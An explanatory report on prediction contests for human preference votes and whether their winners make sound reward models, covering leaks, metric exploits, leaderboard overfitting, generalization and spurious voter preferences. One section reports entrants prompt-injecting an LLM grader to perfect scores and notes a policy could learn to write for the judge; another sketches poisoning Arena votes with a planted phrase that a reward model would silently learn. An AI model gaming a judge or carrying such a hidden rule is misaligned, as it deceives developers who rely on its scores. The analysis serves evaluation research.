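Yüksel suggests combining the similarity score with a classifier that recognizes valid English, but concedes that this would only push entrants toward exploits that are grammatical or that also fool the classifier. The classifier would not catch the mean prompts that are already acceptable English. *Solution Summary* says perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text, would have been a preferable metric. It would take more computation.

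The Chatbot Arena contests were less exposed to this type of fault because they compared probabilities with recorded human votes. If the true probabilities of the outcomes are q_j and an entry submits p_j, its expected log loss is −Σ q_j · ln p_j, which is lowest when every p_j equals q_j. Entrants therefore do best by reporting an honest forecast, and can't gain from a trick like the nonsense string. But log loss protects only the contest, because the winning model is a learned scorer of text, like sentence-t5, and may also overrate some strings.

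### An automatic judge that entrants manipulated

Some contests use a language model to grade free-form answers. In one such contest, run by the platform AIcrowd with Meta, a competitor posting as tereka saw that the top accuracy on one public leaderboard was 1.00 and asked whether the test data had leaked. An organizer replied that the high scores came from prompt injection. This means including text in an answer so that a language model treats the text as an instruction, and here it evidently influenced the grading.

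The organizers were discussing with Meta whether to clarify the rules, add technical protection, or do both. They reserved the right to disqualify entries that exploited a loophole and said they would check all code before announcing the winners. The thread doesn't show how the matter ended.

The judge in this contest, rather than the entries, corresponds to a reward model, because developers also use language models as judges to supply rewards. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to write for the judge instead of answering the user. This was easier to notice in the contest, where a perfect score looked suspicious and a rival complained within the first round. In RLHF, developers hope to see the reward rise steadily, and there are no rivals to object.

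The winning Arena models might resist the crudest forms of this because they return three numbers instead of a written verdict and were trained only to match votes. But Li's team started from a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, and ended every input by asking which response was better. Whether text inside an answer can sway that model is an open question.

### A fault in the platform

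In December 2020, users discovered that Kaggle's website had been sending entrants their own private scores and ranks before contests ended. The page did not display them, but entrants could read them with the browser's developer tools. According to Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API*, Kaggle fixed the bug quickly after users reported it and found that it might have been live since November 18, 2019. The company identified one person it believed had used the bug to gain an advantage, and it expected the results of most closed contests to remain unchanged.

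This bug let an entrant choose between versions of a model by their private scores, though it revealed no labels. Choosing this way inflates private scores, just as repeated submissions inflate public ones. A reward model picked this way would be somewhat worse than its score indicated, but it would not have learned anything false.

### The dispute over the 2024 Chatbot Arena contest

One team that published its code for the 2024 contest wrote that "malicious people" had turned a stable and meaningful contest into one of the worst in Kaggle's history. The team named no one and did not explain what those people had done.

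Other entrants' accounts do not settle the matter. Golubev describes "a significant shake-up" in which his own team dropped to 33rd, but he says Kaggle has had more severe ones and alleges no wrongdoing. Li mentions neither a leak nor a dispute in the fourth-place write-up. There seems to be no reliable public account of what happened, so the complaint is not enough to show that anyone cheated or that cheating affected the prizes.

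The reshuffle is weak evidence either way. At two decimal places, only 0.01 of log loss separates 79th from 119th place, so a small change in scores could move a team dozens of places. The final ranking also switched to post-deadline votes, which is another reason to expect movement. If someone had obtained labels from the earlier test set, those labels would not have covered the new examples, but they could still have disrupted the public leaderboard and misled honest teams about which of their models to keep.

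### How organizers try to prevent leaks

Kaggle staff argue that contests deal with leaks better than most alternatives. Thousands of people examine the data with money at stake, so they find leaks quickly. The organizers can replace the data before they award prizes, as they did in the SETI contest. A published benchmark may stay in use for years after its questions have spread online, a problem that also affects benchmarks for reward models.

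The cases above support this argument only in part. The AIcrowd exploit was discovered early because the score was absurd. But the odd string in Prompt Recovery produced believable scores, and the people who used it kept quiet until the contest ended. The website bug may have lasted 13 months. Prize money gives people a reason to look for faults, but also a reason not to mention the ones they find. A list of leaks also includes only those that somebody discovered, so we can't use it to work out how many went unnoticed.

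The case for contests is stronger on prevention, where organizers have two main methods. They can run submitted code on their own machines without internet access, so it can't send test examples to an outside model. They can also score entries on data created after the deadline, which can't leak beforehand because it doesn't exist yet. The Optiver contest did this, as did the WSDM Cup with Arena votes.

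| Fault | Isolated execution | Test data created after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Clues in row order or file details | Partial: people can't inspect the test files, but their code can | No, if the organizer prepares the new files in the same way |
| Test data published elsewhere | Partial: blocks looking it up, but a team can build the knowledge into its model | Yes |
| Private scores visible early | No | Yes |
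| A metric that overrates some text | No | No |
| A judge open to manipulation | No | No |

Isolated execution did not prevent exploits in Prompt Recovery. Entrants submitted code and never saw the test set, but the exploit needed only the metric, which was public. Entrants also learned about the hidden texts from their scores. ktm's team found by probing that the word "Verse" appeared in 7–9% of the rewritten test texts, and added a rule that put "song" into the guess whenever it did. One way to probe is to submit code that deliberately gives a worthless guess whenever a word appears. If the score then drops from 0.60 to 0.55, about 8% of the scored texts contain that word.

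A preference contest could leak in the same way. For example, a team might measure how many hidden pairs contain an empty answer, or how often the longer answer wins, and adjust its model to match. New votes after the deadline make such details less useful only to the extent that the new pairs differ from the old ones.

Post-deadline votes carry their own risk because entrants can also vote on the public website that collects them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested a related attack in a simulated, offline copy of Chatbot Arena. Roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the chatbot rankings when there was no bot protection or other defenses.

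That work concerns chatbot rankings, and no one has reported trying the same thing on a prediction contest. But an entrant could put a chosen phrase into a thousand prompts, always vote for answer A, and build an entry that predicts A with a probability of 0.99 whenever the phrase appears. LMSYS planned a test set of 25,000 pairs, so if all those votes entered it, they would make up 4% of the set. The entry's loss on them would be about 0.01, compared with about 1.0 for other teams. Its overall score would improve by roughly 0.04, four times the gap between 79th and 119th place.

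Arena can make this attack much harder by detecting coordinated voting or drawing only a small sample of its votes for the test. If the attack succeeded, the model's weights would encode the rule about the phrase. A developer who used the entry as a reward model would probably not notice the rule, since ordinary prompts would never contain the phrase.

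## How contest winners perform on new data

A contest winner can do worse on new data because its score was partly luck, or because the new data comes from a different source. Research on past contests suggests that luck usually accounts for little of a winner's score. But some winners have lost nearly all of their advantage over guessing when the source changed.

### New data from the same source

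An entrant can climb a public leaderboard without knowing anything about the task. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe how in *The Ladder*, for a contest with yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each example, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Suppose the public leaderboard uses 4,000 examples. A random list that scores above 50% gets about 50.6% of them right on average. The majority vote combines these small gains, so after 500 random submissions it gets about 58% of the public examples right. It still gets only 50% of the private examples right, because the public scores contain no information about them. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack, the score on a Kaggle-style leaderboard soon became badly misleading.

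Some real entrants have done a milder version of this. In Kaggle's contest on detecting the Higgs boson, the team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits the feedback entrants get. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose a team's best error rate is 30% and the margin is half a percentage point. The leaderboard would show 30% for a submission with 29.8% errors and for one with 35%, so the team can't tell which of its random changes happened to score slightly better. A second version has no preset margin and instead requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference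 between the new submission and the previous best.

With k submissions and n public examples, the random-guessing attack can raise an ordinary leaderboard's error in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error grows no faster than (log(k)/n)^(1/3). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions therefore multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10, but the upper bound on the Ladder's error by only about 1.3.

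*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an entrant with many accounts can weaken it. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small. The Ladder also protects only the public leaderboard, while the private one decides the prizes. It would help someone choosing a reward model from the final ranking mainly by giving teams more reliable scores for picking their final submissions.

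Entrants overfit much less than they could. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked at all the submissions in a contest, and then at the top 10% by public score, where they expected more overfitting. For the 34 contests scored by accuracy, they also calculated how often randomly splitting a submission's mistakes between the public and private parts of the test set would produce a gap as large as the observed one.

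Public and private scores were close in nearly all the contests. The gaps were somewhat larger among the top submissions but were usually less than one percentage point of accuracy. The statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, but some of these contests had hundreds of thousands of test examples, enough to detect a difference too small to matter. One contest received about 35,000 submissions without a large gap between public and private scores.

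Five of the accuracy contests had larger gaps, and each had a flaw in its test data:

- In a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organizers had not split the data at random.
- In a contest on brain recordings, the roughly 4,000 test examples came from only seven people.
- In the other three, the public or private test set had between 90 and 209 examples.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples, well below the 25,000 that LMSYS planned for the 2024 Chatbot Arena contest.

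The researchers had less evidence for contests like that one. Only 29 of the 120 used log loss or its multiclass version, and Kaggle had released only total scores for those, so the researchers could inspect the plots but not run the test. The study also predates contests in which teams fine-tune large language models. More recently, Bönisch and Losaria found that public and private scores generally improve together during a contest, although both can vary considerably.

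One likely reason for the good results is that entrants submit similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) examined 66 image classifiers built for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Trying a hundred near-copies of one model therefore gives an entrant far fewer than a hundred independent chances to score well by luck.

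### How much luck could help a winner

A private leaderboard prevents teams from tuning to the final test, but it does not remove luck, because the organizer still picks the best of many scores. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, imagine a contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. Any one entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. With 1,000 independent entrants, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. On average, that winner would get 10 of the next 20 tosses right.

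The same calculation for the 2024 Arena contest needs an assumption about how much an entry's loss varies from one pair of answers to the next. A standard deviation of 0.5 is reasonable. For example, if the true chances are 60%, 20% and 20% and an entry predicts exactly those, the standard deviation of its loss is 0.54. The average over 25,000 pairs then has a standard error of

0.5 / √25,000 ≈ 0.0032.

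If all 1,849 entries were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 0.011 below their true log loss. This is because the best of 1,849 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean, and 3.4 × 0.0032 ≈ 0.011. If the true log loss were 1.000, for example, the winner would score about 0.989.

But the errors are not independent. When a voter picks an answer that most people would consider worse, nearly every entry takes a large loss on that pair. Bad luck that all the entries share can't move one above another. If two entries' losses on the same pair have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected lucky advantage shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

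| Correlation between entries' losses | Expected advantage of the best of 1,849 equal entries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 |
| 0.95 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 |

Nobody seems to have published the correlations between entries for this contest. They were probably high, because the best-documented entries were so similar. The entries also differed in quality, so only a smaller group near the top could have won by luck. With 50 equally good entries and a correlation of 0.95, the winner's expected advantage from luck would be about 0.0016.

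Leading entries beat an equal-probability guess by about 0.10. Even if errors were independent, luck would account for only about a tenth of that, and the likelier figure is 2% or 3%. The entries near the top could therefore predict new Arena votes, but their exact order is less certain. The difference of 0.01 between 79th and 119th place is about what luck alone would produce if errors were independent. If errors had a correlation of 0.95, luck would explain a difference of 0.002, but the standings are rounded to two decimals, so they can't show whether the prizewinners were further apart than that.

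Two older contests suggest that top ranks are often, but not always, interchangeable. Blum and Hardt compared the ten leading public submissions in a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using the private data. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first. In the Higgs contest, researchers repeatedly resampled the test data to test the ranking's stability. They found that first place was secure, but second and third could have swapped.

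### Data from elsewhere

The results so far are for new examples from the same source. Kaggle staff argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that this standard is too low for generative AI and that tests should use problems unlike any the system has encountered before. Roelofs and colleagues suspected that changes in the data are a bigger problem than repeated use of a test set. No published study seems to have tested a winning preference predictor on votes from another source. Organizers in other fields have tested their winners on data from other sources, with very different results.

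Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge is a discouraging case. Entrants had to estimate the probability that a video contained a face swapped in by software. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a training set of 119,154 ten-second clips showing 486 paid actors. The public test set had 4,000 clips of other actors. The private test set had 10,000 clips, half showing still more actors and half taken from the internet.

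Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) gives an accuracy of 82.56% for the best model on the public test and 65.18% for the winner on the private test. These are two different models, so the 17-point difference does not measure how far either one fell. A better comparison uses the same model on both kinds of private test video:

| Final place | Public place | Team | Log loss, new actors | Log loss, internet videos |
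|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| 2 | 37 | WM | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| 3 | 6 | NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| 4 | 10 | Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| 5 | 17 | The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 |

An entry that gave every video a probability of 50% would have scored 0.693. On the internet videos, four of the five prizewinners barely beat that score, and the third-placed team did worse. Seferbekov's model gave the correct answer an average probability of about 82% on the actors' videos and 52% on the internet videos (geometric means).

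Dolhansky and colleagues found that, across all the submissions, models that did well on the actors' videos also tended to do well on the internet videos. Among the five winners, NTechLab did best on the actors' videos and worst on the internet ones. This is not good evidence that skill on one hurts skill on the other, because the teams won on their combined score, so a team that was weaker on one half needed to be stronger on the other.

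The log losses also understate how well the winners could tell fakes from genuine videos. The best ROC-AUC on internet videos was 0.734, which means that the model scored a random fake higher than a random genuine video 73% of the time. If its scores were roughly normally distributed and its confidence were accurate, a model with that ability would have a log loss of about 0.60. Overconfidence therefore probably made the winners' log losses worse. Overconfidence alone would not matter in best-of-n, but a model that misorders 27% of pairs would still be a poor guide.

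The PANDA challenge, in which entrants graded prostate cancer from images of biopsies, had a much better outcome. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), who describe it in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, registered their study design in advance. The 1,010 teams trained their algorithms on 10,616 biopsies from one Dutch and one Swedish center. The organizers then chose 15 teams, all from the top 30, and ran their unmodified algorithms on 741 biopsies from the United States and 330 from another Swedish hospital. Different laboratories had prepared and scanned these samples, and the teams never saw them.

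The main metric was quadratically weighted kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement with the expert grades and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalizes an error of two grades four times as much as an error of one. The algorithms averaged 0.931 on new patients from the original centers, 0.862 on the American biopsies and 0.868 on the other Swedish ones. Luck probably raised the first figure a little, because the organizers had used scores on the same 545 biopsies to help choose the teams.

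The average hides a more serious problem with false positives. An algorithm that the organizers singled out as typical correctly cleared 92.9% of the benign biopsies from the original centers but only 75.2% of the American ones, wrongly reporting cancer in about 63 of 254. It still caught 98.6% of the American cancers. Bulten and colleagues think the cutoffs for calling cancer, which the teams had tuned on European samples, did not suit the new data. They suggest recalibrating on a sample from each new site. As with the overconfident deepfake detectors, recalibration may recover some of the lost performance without a new model.

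Even so, the algorithms did about as well overall as practicing pathologists. On 237 American cases, their agreement with the experts was 0.828, compared with 0.820 for 20 general pathologists. The algorithms missed 1.9% of cancers, compared with 7.3% for the pathologists, but raised more false alarms.

The OpenVaccine contest is harder to judge. Its 1,636 teams predicted how fast each part of an RNA molecule breaks down, which matters for storing vaccines. The organizers measured most of the private test molecules while the contest was running, so nobody could have seen the answers (Wayment-Steele, Kladwang and colleagues, 2021, *Deep learning models for predicting RNA degradation via dual crowdsourcing*). These molecules were also longer than the training ones, with 102 measured positions instead of 68, to discourage models that worked only at one length. The top teams kept roughly the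 same ranks on this test set.

The researchers then gave the top two models a harder test with 188 full-length messenger RNAs, which had between 504 and 1,588 positions. They added up each model's predictions over the part of the molecule that the experiment covered, and compared the totals with measured breakdown rates:

| Predictor | Rank correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| Second-placed model | 0.48 |
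| First-placed model | 0.43 |
| Organizers' stronger benchmark | 0.42 |
| Organizers' simple linear model | 0.36 |
| Standard estimate of unpaired positions | 0.25 |
| Approximate limit set by measurement error | 0.88 |

Wayment-Steele and colleagues conclude that the models generalized to the longer molecules. The predictions were much better than chance, but the contest had added little to accuracy on these molecules. On the private test, the winner's error was 22% lower than that of the organizers' stronger benchmark (0.342 against 0.439). On the longer molecules, the winner's correlation was only 0.01 higher than the benchmark's. With 188 molecules, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so that lead could easily be chance. The second-placed model's lead over the winner is also too small to be sure of.

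The paper suggests an application that resembles RLHF, in which a design program could call one of the models repeatedly to search for molecules with the lowest predicted breakdown. Such a search would favor molecules whose stability the model overestimates. The 188-molecule test doesn't cover this, because nobody had designed those molecules to suit the contest models.

The PROVE-AI study (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) tested a skin cancer detector called All Data are Ext on patients who were about to have a biopsy. The detector appears to be the winning entry from Kaggle's 2020 melanoma contest, since it has the same name as the winning team. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* then compared it with dermatologists at eight hospitals. The detector caught 92.1% of melanomas, and the dermatologists caught 73.4%. Its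 balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of melanomas and harmless lesions correctly identified, was 0.798, compared with 0.781 for the dermatologists. These figures imply that the detector correctly cleared only about 68% of harmless lesions, while the dermatologists cleared about 83%. As in PANDA, the algorithm missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms.

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that the organizers ran the top teams' code on a second test set that no entrant had seen and found no major changes in rank. This is good evidence that the teams had not tuned their models to the first test set, but every team's accuracy could still have dropped.

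### What separates the successes from the failures

Factual labels do not seem to be enough to make contest winners perform well on new data. Whether software has swapped a face in a video is a fact, yet the deepfake winners did far worse outside their contest than the PANDA algorithms, whose labels were expert opinions. Those opinions were unusually consistent, however. When European specialists graded American biopsies, their majority verdict agreed with the American reference grades at a kappa of 0.939, and the reverse comparison gave 0.943. An algorithm that learned the grades in one place had therefore learned nearly the same grading standard used in the other.

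It may matter more whether the same clues still work in the new setting. A tumor in California has much the same structure as one in Stockholm, even if the slide has a different color. But the visible traces of a face swap depend on the software that made it, and people who post deepfakes can use any software. The RNA contest falls in between, because the chemistry is the same in a longer molecule, but distant parts can fold together in ways that never occur in the short training molecules.

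The variety of the training data also matters, and the number of examples is a poor measure of it. The deepfake training set was more than ten times as large as PANDA's, but its creators made all the fakes with a handful of methods. The brain-recording contest had the same weakness, because its thousands of examples came from seven people. Variety can't be the whole explanation, though, because PANDA's training data came from only two centers. There are too few contests, each with a different task, to tell how much each factor contributed.

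Facebook planned an outside test for its deepfake contest and warned entrants that they would face unfamiliar videos, but this did not by itself produce a robust model. Wayment-Steele and colleagues speculate that their separately collected test data helped the RNA models generalize, but they had no comparable contest without such data to check this against. The clearer benefit of outside tests is that the organizers learned about the weaknesses before anyone relied on the models. In the deepfake contest, the outside data also counted toward the prizes and changed who won, whereas PANDA's outside tests came after the ranking was final.

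### How far this applies to human preferences

The Arena contests tested entries on votes cast after the deadline, which is strong evidence of how well those entries would predict future votes on the same website. But the contests didn't test entries on votes or ratings from anywhere else, the kind of test that revealed the deepfake detectors' weaknesses.

In some respects a preference predictor is closer to a deepfake detector than to a cancer grader. The answers in the 2024 contest came from more than 70 chatbots, a fairly varied set, but all of them were available by early 2024. Newer chatbots write differently, much as newer face-swapping software leaves different traces. If an entry had learned to recognize the typical style of that period's better models, that style could stop predicting which answer people prefer, or even predict the wrong one. After its own contest, Meta AI tested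 the winning detectors under conditions closer to those of RLHF by asking three universities to try to fool them. The researchers found ways to make the detectors miss fakes and ways to make them flag genuine videos.

Based on the other contests, a winning Arena entry would probably still order answers better than chance on preference data from a new source, but its probabilities would be less reliable. A developer could correct part of that with a modest sample of votes from that source. The winner's lead over lower-ranked entries could also disappear, as the RNA winner's lead over a simple benchmark nearly did, so it would be sensible to test several top entries instead of only the winner.

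But the comparison is limited, because preferences can't be checked against a physical fact such as a tumor. PANDA's organizers could ask specialists on two continents for the correct grade and get nearly the same answer. Several PANDA teams improved their training data by removing or changing grades that disagreed strongly with their models' predictions, on the assumption that the pathologist had made a mistake. Doing that with chatbot votes would remove some careless clicks, but also the sincere votes of people with unusual tastes. A winning entry may also be right about Arena's voters but misjudge which answers a group of lawyers or schoolchildren would choose, and more votes from Arena would not fix that.

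## What preference predictors learn from voters' choices

A contest entry that predicts Arena votes well has learned what Arena's visitors tend to choose, whatever their reasons. Some of those reasons would also make a good training signal, but others depend on who visits the site, which chatbots wrote the answers, or how carefully visitors read them.

### Who votes, and on what

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the site shortly before the first Kaggle contest. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, has more conversations (about 339,000) but only 143 raters. Arena does not define a "better" answer for its voters. Chiang and colleagues sorted the voters' prompts into 600 topics, and the largest topic covered only 1% of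 the prompts.

The crowd is less varied than those figures suggest. Chiang and colleagues expected it to consist mainly of hobbyists and researchers who want to try the latest models, and they warned that the prompts might not represent specialized professional work. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site rejects prompts longer than 12,000 characters, which excludes most long documents. It also cites a count of topics in 33,000 released conversations, where dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

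Arena visitors also submit repeated prompts. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at Cohere, examined about 197,000 prompts that Arena had sent to the company's models. Removing duplicates eliminated about 20% of the prompts in an average month, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Unless a contest organizer removes such repeats, a test on the next month's votes will include prompts the predictor has already seen in training.

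The prompts change considerably over longer periods. The non-English share rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena now reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, so the 2024 contest sampled a much smaller, earlier crowd.

### How noisy a single vote is

Each Arena prompt gets only one vote, so the data can't show how often two visitors would agree. Chiang and colleagues instead had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 of the pairs again. These experts didn't know which chatbot had written which answer and spent three to five minutes on each pair, checking facts with a search engine.

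| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors agree with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors agree with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts agree | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among visitors | 81.2% | 76.3% |

Chiang and colleagues regard this as evidence of decent vote quality. But GPT-4-Turbo was much the stronger chatbot, and people agree often when one side usually wins. Against Llama-2-13B it won 81.2% of the time with visitors and 89.4% with the first expert. If we ignore ties, two people choosing independently at those rates would agree on

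0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 0.75

of the pairs, slightly more than the 72.8% observed. In the other three comparisons with visitors, agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points above chance. The sample is small, so these are rough figures, but they suggest that a single vote says little about which of two particular answers is better.

Careless clicks do limited damage. If 70% of attentive voters prefer an answer and a fifth of all voters click at random, the answer still wins with 66% of the votes. Errors that many voters share are worse, because more data does not average them out. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between visitors and experts to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If visitors regularly miss errors in fluent answers, a perfect predictor of votes would favor those answers too. People can also vote to manipulate the results, as the simulated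 attack on Arena's rankings showed.

### Features that predict a vote

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find out what voters respond to without guessing in advance. Their method, WIMHF, which they first published in October 2025, works as follows:

1. Convert both answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other.
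2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds this difference from a short list of features. Here it had 32 features, with about four active for a typical pair.
3. Have a language model describe each feature in words after reading five pairs where it is strong, and test the description on 300 other pairs.
4. Estimate how each feature changes the chance of winning when the difference in length stays the same.

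The last step fits the formula

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + β · z + γ · ℓ),

where z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β shows how much the feature matters.

The researchers applied this to seven collections of preference data, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. The features alone predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5. A reward model they trained on the same data reached 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. A few describable features are therefore enough to predict much of what the reward model predicts, although it may not use the same features.

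In the Arena data, answers with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 points higher. Answers that refused the request had a win rate 31 points lower, the largest effect of any feature. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the refusal was often the right response to a toxic request and that the winning answer often contained unsafe content.

Voters' preference against refusals carries over into reward models. Movva and colleagues trained one on Arena votes and tested it on the safety questions of *RewardBench 2*, where it chose correctly 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they reversed the labels of the 1,000 training pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2% with no significant loss on other skills. The contest winners learned from the same kind of votes, so they may have the same fault.

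Other groups of people have different preferences from Arena's voters. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chances of being preferred on Arena and Reddit but lowered them in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters liked an informal tone, which raters in another collection, PRISM, disliked most.

Arena's operators have measured style more directly. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula that ranks the chatbots:

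P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, z is the difference in style, and γ is the effect of that difference. For length, LMSYS calculates z as (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B) and then rescales it. Before rescaling, z is only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

The coefficient for length was 0.249. If the rescaling sets one unit to one standard deviation, then when two chatbots are equally strong, an answer one unit longer wins about 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.02 to 0.03. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so lists seem to help mostly because they come with longer answers. Adjusting for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from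 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

LMSYS found almost no effect of formatting beyond length, while Movva and colleagues found a large one. One likely reason is that LMSYS accounted for which chatbots were competing and Movva and colleagues did not. If the stronger chatbots also use more headings and lists, an analysis that ignores which chatbots are competing can mistake the effect of their other strengths for an effect of formatting. The two analyses also covered different prompts and measured formatting differently, which may explain part of the gap.

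*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, published in November 2026, supports the smaller estimate. The analysis covered 128,317 English-language votes on 105 chatbots and also accounted for each chatbot's general appeal. An answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time, while an answer with the same increase in lists, headers or bold text won less than 52% of the time.

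They also had a language model score every answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. A typical voter had a 73% chance of choosing an answer that scored 7 over an otherwise identical one that scored 3, but only a 57% chance of choosing a 10 over a 7. One standard deviation of extra length therefore influenced voters more than an increase in accuracy from 7 to 10. Errors in the model's scores probably make accuracy look somewhat less important to voters than it is.

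The effect of tone also shrinks after accounting for other differences. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The personalization study, which held accuracy, length and the chatbot constant, found that answers with a positive tone won about 51% of the time, although it classified tone differently. Arena also found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them.

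Voters may care even more about appearance when checking the content takes effort. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes on complete data analyses that AI agents had produced for users. In 37 pairs, three language-model judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 15 of these pairs. The sample is small, and the judges could have been wrong about which report was more correct.

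### Spurious features or real tastes?

Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the votes should measure. If the goal is to know what Arena's visitors like, a predictor should learn their fondness for long answers. But length is only a clue to which answer serves the user better, and it stops working when a policy adds words that do not help.

| Feature | Case for a real taste | Case for a spurious feature |
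|---|---|---|
| Length | Many visitors want detail, and showing the steps can improve an answer | Voters may mistake length for thoroughness |
| Headings, lists, tables | They make an answer easier to scan | Stronger chatbots may simply use them more |
| Cheerful tone, emoji | Some people enjoy a friendly answer | The advantage mostly disappears after adjusting for other differences |
| Willingness to answer toxic requests | Visitors consistently choose it | None that is convincing |
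| Style typical of a strong chatbot | It may stand in for quality that is hard to measure | Voters don't see the chatbot's name before voting |

Voters' preference for longer answers seems to be partly spurious and partly real. The personalization study estimates that only 9% of users prefer shorter answers, but also that the value of length depends on the prompt. LMSYS warns that its adjustment for length can't separate length from useful content that makes an answer longer, and it proposed randomized trials to measure the effects. Until someone runs them, it would be reasonable to treat a general bonus for length as spurious and a preference for detail on prompts that need it as real.

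Formatting and emoji look more like tastes, but people disagree about them. An answer with a table wins 54% of the time on average, yet an estimated 42% of users prefer the answer without one. An estimated 46% dislike emoji. The researchers inferred these shares from separate votes and did not follow individuals, so some of the disagreement may come from the same person wanting different things on different days.

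Voters seem to sincerely dislike refusals, so their preference against them is hard to dismiss as spurious. A developer may still not want to train on it. Better prediction won't help, because the most accurate predictor of these votes would reward unsafe answers most reliably.

Community Alignment, another dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, contains a clearer spurious feature. Answers that stressed sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although most raters were politically center or left-leaning. Examples suggested that the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when the user asks about it.

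Log loss treats all these features alike, because anything that predicts the vote improves an entry's score. Contest entries also have no information about who is voting, so they have to average over people who disagree. In a simulation from the personalization study, a system picked the best of ten chatbots' answers for each user. Its picks beat the best single chatbot's answers 65% of the time when it was given the user's tastes and 54% when it was given only the prompt. Some of what looks like noise in a contest is therefore probably real disagreement, and a policy trained on the average taste would give tables to people who don't want them.

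### Recognizing the chatbot instead of judging the answer

An entry can improve its score by recognizing a strong chatbot's style, without evaluating the answer's content. When GPT-4-Turbo is paired with Llama-2-13B, always predicting an 81.2% chance that GPT-4-Turbo wins would give a log loss of about 0.48, compared with 0.69 for an even guess (again ignoring ties). Most Arena pairs are more evenly matched, so the average gain would be smaller. Nobody seems to have measured how much the winning entries rely on recognizing style.

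The shortcut doesn't help in RLHF, where all the answers come from one policy. In the personalization data, differences between chatbots' averages account for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the rest comes from differences between answers from the same chatbot. An entry that relies on the shortcut could also reward the policy for imitating a popular chatbot's style.

Reward models misjudge some chatbots. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score chatbots' answers to 805 questions, then compared the chatbots' average scores with their Arena ratings. Higher-rated chatbots generally scored higher, but some chatbots, notably Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, scored far above what their ratings justified, sometimes higher than much stronger systems. The overrated chatbots had all gone through preference optimization (training on preference data).

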